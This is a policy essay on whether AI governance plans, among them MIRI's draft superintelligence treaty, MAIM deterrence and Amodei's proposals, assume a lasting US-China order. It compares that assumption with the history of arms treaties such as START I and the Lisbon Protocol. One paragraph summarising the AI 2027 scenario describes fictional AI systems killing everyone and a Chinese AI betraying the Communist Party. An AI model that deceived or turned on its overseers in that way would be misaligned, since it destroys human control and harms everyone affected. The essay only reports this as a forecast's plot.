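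Gabbard also rejected a finished draft of the next edition. Her office said the draft broke professional standards to promote a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* (2025). Former officials told The New York Times that its material on climate change had become awkward for the administration. Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without seeing the draft.

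The intelligence agencies' yearly public report has a much shorter horizon. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers threats "primarily during the next year".

### Current forecasts for the 2030s

People often confuse two kinds of forecast that can't be compared directly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' probability estimates. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, reports the share of experts who say they expect an event. If every expert thought an invasion of Taiwan was 55 percent likely, all of them might say they expect it, and the survey result would be 100 percent. The result would be zero if they all thought it was 40 percent likely.

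The Metaculus forecast for *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) rose from 9 percent in late 2024, with 433 forecasters, to 15 percent in mid-November 2025, with 575. If the yearly risk stays constant, 15 percent over about nine years implies roughly 30 percent over twenty.

But the site also gave 15 percent for a US-China war before 2050, which would mean no risk between 2035 and 2050. If the annual risk were constant, the 2050 figure should be about 35 percent. Far fewer people had answered the 2050 question, so the 2035 forecast is probably the better one. Many of Tetlock's forecasters also raised their probabilities too little for longer periods.

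Around 2025, Metaculus users put the chance of a full-scale Chinese invasion of Taiwan within ten years at about 25 percent, and the chance of an American military response to one at 65 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 16 percent chance of both, which fits the forecast of a US-China war well. The forecast for *Will there be a China-Russia war by 2035?* was far lower, at 1.5 percent in January 2025.

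The Atlantic Council's survey ran from November 14 to December 5, 2025, and had 447 respondents. About half were American, around three quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50.

| Event by 2036 | Share of experts who expect it |
|---|---|
| China tries to take Taiwan by force | 70% |
| China is the leading economic power | 58% |
| NATO no longer exists in its current form | 44% |
| A world war among great powers | Just over 40% |
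| Russia breaks up internally | 36% |
| The European Union breaks up | 22% |
| The United States is the dominant power | 7% |
| China is the dominant power | 4% |

About nine in ten expected the United States and China to compete for supremacy in a bipolar or multipolar world, which leaves open whether there will be two poles or several. Some answers are also less dramatic than they look. "No longer exists in its current form" could describe a NATO under European leadership, and 61 percent thought the United States would still have the central role. The figure on Taiwan has risen from 50 percent to 65 and then 70 in two years.

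Other answers vary a lot from year to year. A year earlier, 48 percent of the experts thought someone would use a nuclear weapon within a decade, and *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) put nuclear use among its headline scenarios. In the latest survey, the figure was 22 percent. The true ten-year risk is unlikely to have fallen by half in twelve months, so the answers probably depend heavily on the news.

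Bland (2026) reports in a September Semafor column, *How China can muddle through to superpower status*, that some experts believe China could become a peerless superpower by 2036. The Atlantic Council's experts mostly don't expect that. Lipsky and Yin think even the 58 percent who expect China to have the leading economy are very likely wrong.

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) surveyed more than 350 experts on how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. About 46 percent expected two or three, and 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups. Only 10 percent answered near the middle of the scale, so an average of the answers would describe a future that few of the experts expect.

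By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems had tied with a team of professional forecasters on Metaculus questions. Those questions cover far shorter periods than 25 years, though, and skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to longer periods. Emerson Brooking, in the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), worries that people will hand prediction over to AI because it "feels good enough", whether or not it is. Nobody can score a twenty-year forecast made today until 2046. Tetlock's 1997 questions can't provide a quicker test, because a system trained on recent text has already been exposed to the answers.

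## Where AI governance plans assume two stable powers

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, published a draft treaty against building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt lasting "potentially decades" and puts the treaty under a council with two members, the United States and China.

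Few AI plans are this explicit about who would be in charge, but many depend on the same two countries. The assumption that the two-power order will last combines five claims, which can fail separately:

1. Both states survive.
2. Both regimes survive, so that the Communist Party still governs China and the United States is still a democracy.
3. The United States and China stay the top two in AI.
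4. The allies that control the chip supply stay aligned with Washington.
5. No third country, company or other group becomes able to decide the outcome.

If the Communist Party lost power, China might keep its borders, data centers and engineers, but the new government could abandon the old one's agreements. A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of AI chips even if the US and Chinese governments both stayed in power.

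### A treaty with two vetoes

The MIRI draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP anywhere in the world would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body that runs the system day to day.

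Under this arrangement, no new training run in the monitored range could get both signatures if either government stopped functioning. The articles on governance, amendment and withdrawal don't settle whether the other government could then act alone. They could be read as giving it control of AI training worldwide, or as leaving nobody in control. The technical body's director could tighten the limits in an emergency, but only for thirty days without the council's approval. The existing bans would at least stay in force, since loosening them also takes consensus.

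The rules for leaving the treaty are written for a government that chooses to leave. It must give twelve months' notice and either give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, such as kill switches that would let each country shut off the other's chips. A government that had just broken up couldn't give notice or collect its chips, and the safety of a kill switch would depend on who ended up controlling it.

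The draft does allow for some change. Scher and colleagues say the two countries are the primary actors "today and for the foreseeable future", but the council can admit new members, and all parties would meet every three years to review the treaty. An appendix describes a path to the treaty as "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". The path begins with bilateral steps, such as a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and a later step is to adapt the agreement to "a changing geopolitical environment". These provisions suit a gradual change, such as the rise of India, much better than a sudden collapse.

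The treaty also depends heavily on preventing third parties from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". They expect most other states to join under pressure from the US and China, and they would allow sabotage and military strikes as a last resort against states that tried to build superintelligence.

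Better algorithms make exclusion harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could do that much computing in about a week and cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft treaty therefore also bans much AI research, which is probably its most controversial feature.

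### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known alternative to a treaty is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and moving to strikes on data centers if those failed. Each state would expect this and so would have less reason to try.

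*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That seems right about motives, but it is much less certain that a state could detect such a project in time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and lists the difficulty of detecting AI among the standard objections to the comparison.

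MAIM doesn't need the United States and China to be evenly matched, because a country that is a year behind in AI can still attack a data center. It doesn't need exactly two powers either, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe their approach as a "Multipolar Strategy". But deterrence probably gets harder as the number of states grows. With four powers instead of two, a victim of sabotage has three suspects instead of one, and six pairs of states could misread each other instead of one.

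State collapse is a bigger problem for MAIM than a new great power would be. If China broke up, there might be no government able to stop US AI projects, or there might be several with some ability to sabotage and poor information about each other. Hendrycks and colleagues limit this risk by treating the standoff as temporary, writing that it is "not meant to persist for decades".

They also plan for the loss of the chip supply. They warn that an invasion of Taiwan could make China "a unipolar force" in AI, and want the United States to build advanced chip plants at home.

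### Plans built on an American lead

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, was probably the most widely read AI forecast of that year. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese one called DeepCent, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. In both of the scenario's endings, the two countries' AI systems negotiate a settlement. In one, the AIs then kill everyone around 2030. In the other, China's AI betrays the Communist Party, which falls in a bloodless coup.

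The scenario does include the fall of a great power's regime within about five years of publication. But AI causes the fall, and everything before it depends on two governments and a handful of companies. The later AI Futures Model, from December 2025, updates the team's estimates of how fast AI will progress but doesn't forecast politics.

Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who both worked on AI in the Biden White House, published "The AI Grand Bargain" in the 2025 *Foreign Affairs* issue *The New Tools of Power*. The bargain is between Washington and American technology companies, not between Washington and Beijing. The government would help with electricity, skilled immigration and security, and the companies would help the government use AI for national defense. China appears as the competitor in what the subtitle calls "the Innovation Race". The plan could survive China's collapse, but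 it would be in trouble if American politics made cooperation between the government and the companies impossible.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed new rules for the companies building the most capable models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, follows up a September essay that called for a slowdown, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through Amodei's five principles:

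- companies must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders must test and audit them
- evaluators inside the companies get access like an employee's
- a speed limit applies to AI systems that build their own successors
- the government can slow the most advanced development

The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Congress could pass all of these proposals without an agreement with China, so they don't depend on the Chinese state or regime lasting. Amodei also writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", so he doesn't assume only two players. But if only American companies wait, how much this hurts the United States depends on how far behind the others are.

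A policy paper from Anthropic compares two scenarios for 2028 and argues that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". In the bad scenario, China wins by using American computing power. According to Semafor, an earlier essay by Amodei also called for democracies to outpace autocracies and for export controls on chips to China. Such a plan requires an American lead, which is a stronger condition than two stable powers, and the cooperation of the allies that make chip equipment.

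It could also make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach. Hatz describes work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that a country's rivals can't be expected to see proposals to lock in its technological lead as fair. Their example is the 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear technology, which the Soviet Union rejected.

### Which plan needs which claim

"Yes" means that the plan would probably fail if the claim turned out to be false. The entries are judgments, and some are close.

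| Plan | Both states survive | Both regimes survive | US and China stay the top two in AI | Chip allies stay aligned | No decisive third power or group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes | Mostly: a new regime would have to accept the treaty | Yes | Partly: the chipmakers must accept inspections | Yes |
| MAIM | Yes | Partly: new leaders must still be deterrable | No | Partly: less if the US makes its own chips | Partly: more states make it harder |
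| *AI 2027* | Until about 2030 | No: one ending has the Chinese regime fall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The AI Grand Bargain" | US only | US only | Needs an American lead | Yes | Partly |
| Amodei's proposals | US only | US only | Easier with an American lead | Helps | Partly: rivals could race ahead |

Two of the five plans could still work if China stopped being a great power, but none could easily work if the United States did. The two presented as international, the treaty and MAIM, are the most vulnerable to a breakup of either country.

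### How far China is behind in AI

The gap between the two countries looks small or large depending on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download), was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

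These estimates compare publicly available models. The leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gap may be larger. Even so, a three-month gap is about as long as the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei discusses. If American companies waited that long once and Chinese companies didn't, most of the American lead in public models could disappear, and repeated waits would reduce it further.

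China may also be catching up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) cites an unnamed official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Washington is right, a third country could use distillation too, and China's second place would be less secure than its benchmark scores suggest.

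The gap in computing power is much wider. A 2025 Epoch AI study of AI supercomputers found that, as of March of that year, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15 percent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, so the shares are rough, and they are now more than a year and a half old. But the ratio is five to one, so the shares could be off by a good deal and the United States would still have a large lead. The gap matters most for running huge numbers of AI systems at once, because a country that copies a model still needs the computing power to run it.

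All other countries shared the remaining 10 percent or so. France has Mistral, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain but belongs to an American company. No third country has both the chips and its own company near the frontier. The evidence that AI has two leading powers is therefore stronger than the evidence that those powers are equal.

Coauthorship and citation patterns in AI research also point to two centers. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, analyzed about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, and the papers that cited them, to count how often researchers from each pair of countries wrote papers together or cited each other. Raw counts favor big countries. In 2021, for example, Italy wrote 198 papers with France and only 52 with Tunisia, but those were 15 percent of Tunisia's joint papers and 5 percent of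 Italy's. To correct for size, they compared each count with randomized networks that kept every country's totals roughly the same.

By this measure, the United States and China have been moving apart since 2000, even though they write more papers together. In 2017–2021, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17. The study also suggests that India may be becoming a third center, because its research output has grown rapidly and its ties with the United States have weakened. India's rise would matter more if it also had the computing power.

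### The countries that make the chips

Advanced AI chips usually depend on companies in at least five places. Nvidia designs most of them in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-speed memory placed next to the processor. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals and much of the other equipment.

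Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Washington's control over that access depends on its allies. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their own export rules in 2023, a year after Washington restricted sales to China. If either country relaxed them, China could buy better chipmaking machines, though its factories would probably need years to make good use of them. The loss of Taiwan's factories would have an almost immediate effect.

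The US government can also reverse its own policy. On December 8, 2025, six days after the hearing, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Other chips are smuggled in, and Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China that way. So the allied governments wouldn't fully control which chips reach China even if they all agreed.

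Among the four allied suppliers, South Korea and Taiwan were moving toward China in AI research and away from the United States, while Japan and the Netherlands were building closer ties with both. Japan's ties grew faster with China than with the United States. The data end in 2021, before the main American chip controls, and research co-authorship is a poor guide to a government's export policy, so these trends are weak evidence that an ally would defect. They do show that the suppliers have something to lose if the two blocs separate completely.

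A treaty between Washington and Beijing would need the same suppliers, but to track every new chip. Including Taiwan would be awkward because China doesn't recognize it as a state that could sign. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a separate government but still accepts international inspections of its nuclear sites under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

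### Brokers and coalitions of middle powers

Some proposals focus on middle powers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) looks at "technological swing states", the middle powers with real technical capacity and room to maneuver between Washington and Beijing. Nobody fully understands how modern AI systems reach their answers, including the companies that build them. Tran argues that regulators therefore have to rely on tests, audits and certificates, much as they approve a drug after trials even when they don't know exactly why it works. The United States and China can't easily verify each other's claims about AI, so a third country with trusted testing institutions could certify systems for both.

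Tran's three cases, South Korea, Singapore and India, can use this position by delaying commitments to keep access to both sides, siding with each power on different issues, or translating between the two sets of rules. The idea has an advantage over a two-member council, because a testing institute in Singapore would still exist if the American or Chinese government fell. But it is unclear whether either power would accept the institute's verdicts. In MIRI's draft, the two governments insist on sending their own inspectors, which seems realistic.

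A broker also needs both sides' trust, and the research data on this is discouraging. All three of Tran's cases were moving toward China and away from the United States by Gallo and colleagues' measure. The countries building ties with both were France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel, most of them American allies. Gallo and colleagues think the European Union is particularly well placed to act as a bridge.

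Other middle-power plans aim to restrain the superpowers. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that middle powers band together, monitor AI development, and use trade restrictions and other pressure against any country that tries to build superintelligence. The coalition is supposed to grow until even the superpowers find it better to join. This plan doesn't depend on either superpower lasting, so it is the least tied to the present order. But it needs many governments to accept costly trade fights with their largest customers, and several of them rely on the United States for defense.

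In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to coordinate AI rules internationally, with its headquarters probably in Shanghai. The Trump administration had published a plan for winning the AI race three days earlier. An organization with many members could survive a change in any one member's rank, but one that depends on Chinese money and leadership would weaken if China did. WAICO could also pull countries away from rules written in Washington or Brussels, so a wider membership wouldn't necessarily mean a single set of rules.

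### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The direct talks have produced much less than any of these plans would need. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in 2024 to talk about AI. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did not join the governments' statement at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, though the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges there.

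The two governments' written policies have more in common than this record suggests. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The researchers used their own judgment to decide what counted as overlap, and agreeing on paper that AI should be reliable is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into a data center.

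Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was one of the main American sources for Siddiqui and colleagues. Trump revoked it in January 2025, before their paper came out, and his administration has avoided the word "safety". They expect American interests in standards, export controls and some diplomacy to continue under any president. That is plausible, but an ordinary election can still remove part of the basis for an agreement, even if the great-power order doesn't change.

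The talks have continued under Trump. At talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the November Reuters report. The understanding on nuclear weapons is not a treaty, so a later government in either country could drop it without formally withdrawing.

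## What happened to arms agreements when a party changed or collapsed

On July 31, 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later, but the treaty survived. No other great power has broken up while it had a major arms agreement with its chief rival, so START I is the closest precedent for a US-China AI treaty that loses one of its parties. Governments in full control of their countries ended the other major arms agreements of the past century or let them lapse.

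### START I and the Lisbon Protocol

START I required each side to go from roughly 10,000 deployed strategic warheads, the kind that could reach the other's homeland, to 6,000 at most, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. When the Soviet Union broke up, a large part of its arsenal was outside Russia. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* gives these estimates for 1991:

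| Country | Strategic warheads | Tactical (battlefield) warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,900 | 2,275 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,410 | uncertain |
| Belarus | 100 | 725 |

The Soviet collapse left Ukraine with the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world and no obligations under START I, which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified. In January 1992, President Boris Yeltsin said that Russia considered itself the legal successor to Soviet arms control obligations, but that didn't settle who was responsible for the missiles in Ukraine.

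The tactical warheads were reportedly all back in Russia by the end of 1992. To deal with the strategic weapons, the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed a protocol to START I in Lisbon on May 23, 1992. Under its first article, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Lisbon Protocol* (1992), the four former Soviet republics took on the Soviet Union's treaty obligations as its successor states. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as countries without nuclear weapons. The protocol changed the parties to START I but kept the treaty's limits.

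START I took another two and a half years to enter into force. Kazakhstan ratified it in July 1992 and Belarus in February 1993. The Russian parliament refused to let it take effect until all three countries had joined the NPT, so the treaty depended on Ukraine, where many officials saw Russia as a threat and wanted to keep a deterrent. In November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament offered to dismantle 36 percent of the missiles and bombers on its territory and 42 percent of the warheads. Washington and Moscow both rejected the offer.

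In January 1994 the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed a better deal. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia and could watch the dismantling. Russia would return some of the uranium as fuel for Ukrainian power plants, and the United States would help with the costs. Ukraine also got security assurances. It joined the NPT on December 5, 1994, and START I entered into force the same day. The last strategic weapons left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996.

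Much of the American money came through a program named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Congress created it in late 1991, before the Soviet Union formally dissolved, and let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The money was available almost at once and amounted to less than 0.2 percent of the American defense budget.

The money would not have been enough if Moscow had lost control of the arming and launch codes. Moscow kept that control, so Ukraine could bargain with its warheads but could not soon have used them to deter anyone. The United States and Russia also both wanted a single nuclear successor, so the three other governments could not play one off against the other. Warheads are also physical objects, which inspectors can count and trains can carry away.

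Some luck was also involved. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus twice threatened to keep some weapons if NATO put nuclear weapons in Poland, and he finished the transfers only during a constitutional crisis at home.

Russia broke its security assurances to Ukraine when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. START I itself worked very well. According to Sokov, the United States and Russia had cut far below its limits by the time its fifteen-year term ended in 2009. But a government that inherits dangerous weapons in a future breakup will know what happened to Ukraine and will probably ask for more than Ukraine got.

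### How obligations pass to a new government or state

A treaty binds a state, so in law a revolution or an election leaves it in place. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, notes that international lawyers read the exceptions narrowly, including the one for changed circumstances. In practice, new regimes pick and choose. Iran's revolutionary government kept the shah's commitment to the NPT after 1979, although inspectors later caught it hiding nuclear work. Hitler openly threw off the arms limits of the Versailles treaty in 1935. (The democratic governments before him had been evading them quietly for years.)

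Treaty obligations are harder to sort out when a state breaks up. Under a 1978 United Nations convention, the state's treaties continue to bind each successor state unless this would defeat a treaty's purpose. But only about two dozen states have joined the convention, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The great powers therefore settle succession case by case, as they did in Lisbon.

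Governments sometimes never settle whether a treaty survives the collapse of one of its parties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles, was in force when the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1997 the United States signed an agreement naming four successor states, but the Senate never voted on it, and some American opponents argued that the treaty had died with the Soviet Union. Washington and Moscow continued to observe the treaty because both wanted to.

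Arms agreements fare much worse when two governments claim to be the successor. After the Chinese civil war, the government on Taiwan kept China's seat at the United Nations until 1971, and it signed, in China's name, the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The government in Beijing, which had the bomb program, did not sign the treaty and exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964.

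### Agreements that ended while the states survived

| Agreement | In force | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan wanted equality with Britain and the United States | Japan gave notice; the treaty ended for everyone |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Washington wanted missile defenses against smaller states | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Alleged Russian cheating; China's missiles | The United States withdrew |
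| START I | 1994–2009 | The Soviet Union broke up before ratification | Four successors joined; it ran its full term |
| New START | 2011–2026 | The war in Ukraine; China's growing arsenal | Russia suspended it; it expired |

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the total battleship tonnage of five powers. Britain and the United States could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The fixed ratio favored Britain and the United States, and in the 1930s Japan's navy and its increasingly military government refused to stay at 60 percent of their tonnage. Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934. In November 1937, less than a year after the limits lapsed, it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the treaty's weight limit for a single ship.

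Japan had stopped accepting its rank, though it hadn't collapsed or become the leading state, and all five parties still existed. This case should worry anyone who wants to freeze a ratio of AI chips between two countries.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two countries had finished destroying these missiles, 2,692 in all, by June 1991, before the Soviet Union dissolved. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so inspectors had no right to check when the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile.

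China was the other problem. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would have violated the INF Treaty had China belonged to it. According to Ivanova (2026), President Trump announced the American withdrawal on February 1, 2019, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next day, and the treaty ended on August 2. Belarus, a Soviet successor state, said that September that it would keep observing the treaty, but this did not save what had been a bargain between two large powers.

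New START, signed in 2010, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each. Dumbacher notes in *Nukes Without Limits* that it could be extended only once. President Biden agreed to the extension in 2021, two weeks after taking office and days before the treaty would have lapsed. The Trump administration had offered only a short extension with conditions that Russia rejected, so with a different election result the treaty might have ended in 2021 instead of 2026.

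Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* lists his conditions for returning, including an end to American support for Ukraine. Albertson (2026) calls what was left of the treaty "a hollow shell", which is a bit harsh. Inspections had stopped, but the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes an American assessment, made with high confidence, that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024.

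In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits informally for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026), and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Six days later the Russian foreign minister said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

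Trump has asked for a treaty that includes China. China answers that its arsenal is far smaller and that the United States and Russia should cut theirs first. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that arms control talks with the United States were long overdue (*Kremlin says Russia-US arms control talks should have resumed 'yesterday'*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Three weeks later a Russian deputy foreign minister told RIA Novosti, a state news agency, that he saw no preconditions for them.

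Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. Trump also said that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. As of early December, the United States and Russia have no binding limits on their strategic weapons.

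RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) argues that another extension would not have solved the underlying problem, because Washington now has to plan for Russia and China together. By that reading, a change in the number of great powers ended New START, whereas START I survived the breakup of the Soviet Union.

### How often states leave treaties

Countries rarely leave treaties or international organizations. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 and only 572 unilateral exits, about one for every 130 ratifications. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* counts 488 departures from international organizations between 1914 and 2022, of which 387 were withdrawals, and finds no increase in the past 10 to 15 years. Withdrawals happened in about 2 percent of country-years. At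 that rate, a country's chance over twenty years of leaving at least one of the many organizations it belongs to is roughly one in three.

*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a dissertation covering every publicly registered treaty from 1919 to 2019, finds more than 4,800 withdrawals. States leave security agreements less often than economic, labor or environmental ones, but exits peak during global transitions such as decolonization and the end of the Cold War. An exit rate averaged mostly over quiet years will therefore be too low for years when the order is changing.

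These rates also come mainly from treaties with many members, which continue when one member leaves, whereas an agreement between two countries ends. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, brought into force six agreements limiting missiles or warheads. Two ended when the United States withdrew, and the other four expired or were replaced by a new agreement. Six agreements are a very small sample, but two in six is much higher than one in 130.

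Helfer argues that withdrawing from a treaty is very different from cheating on it, because a state that gives notice is following rules it agreed to and often wants to renegotiate. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to put pressure on them, and later rejoined. The penalty for leaving seems modest. Schmidt finds that a treaty's other members ratify 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years, and that countries outside the treaty don't react similarly. A penalty that small would do little to deter a government that thinks superintelligence is at stake.

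### Expiry dates, new members and inspections

The ABM and INF treaties had no end date and lasted about thirty years each, while the three agreements with fixed terms lasted 13 to 15 years. The end dates probably don't explain the whole difference, because governments may choose fixed terms when they trust each other less. But a fixed term lets an agreement end without any government withdrawing. New START expired this way, whereas President George W. Bush had to announce that he was leaving the ABM Treaty, wait six months and defend the decision.

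An expiry date is supposed to force a new negotiation, and sometimes it works. The United States and Russia had a replacement for START I in force fourteen months after it lapsed. The naval powers met in London to replace the Washington Naval Treaty, but Japan walked out in January 1936.

The Lisbon Protocol succeeded in adding parties because the three newcomers wanted recognition, money and fuel, and had weapons they couldn't use. Efforts to add China have failed because it would have to accept limits it doesn't have now. A clause for admitting new members would therefore help if a party broke up, but would do little to bring in a rising third power. India, for example, could one day refuse to join an AI treaty on the same grounds China gives now.

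Verification depends partly on whose cooperation it needs. Satellites can photograph missile silos no matter who governs the country, which helps explain why American analysts could still assess Russian numbers after 2023. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026) is more concerned about losing shared information and the regular channel for raising disputes, because each side may now plan for the worst.

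### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Hatz lists the usual objections to learning about AI from nuclear history: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies build it, people disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two cases aren't closely alike, since finding out that a nuclear method would fail for AI is itself a lesson. START I is a useful comparison in this sense.

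AI chips are fairly similar to warheads. They are physical, expensive and made by a few companies. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would locate them and gather them into monitored sites. If a country broke up, its successors could in principle hand over the chips or accept inspectors, as Ukraine did with its missiles. But a trained model is a file, so its owner can hand it over and keep a copy, and no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone.

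Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, considers an AI version of the code locks on nuclear weapons. He finds that sharing the more complex kinds of nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Governments would have to build AI locks in before a crisis, just as Moscow already had the nuclear codes when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

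A bigger difference is that delay matters more for AI. START I took three years to enter into force after the Soviet breakup, and a warhead was no more dangerous in 1994 than in 1991. If the computing needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall 27-fold during three years of negotiation. Their proposed ban on much AI research is meant to slow this decline, but a country that was breaking up would have trouble enforcing it.

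The successors would also have more reason to refuse. Ukraine claimed ownership of its warheads in 1993 partly for the energy in their plutonium and uranium, and reactor fuel was enough to settle that part of the claim. A data center full of AI chips would be worth far more to a new government short of money, and it might belong to a private company.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both preferred that nobody else could. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad AI agreement before they have similar ideas of a stable balance in AI. In 1992, Washington and Moscow already agreed that replacing the Soviet Union with four nuclear powers would be a disaster, so they only had to settle the details in the Lisbon Protocol.

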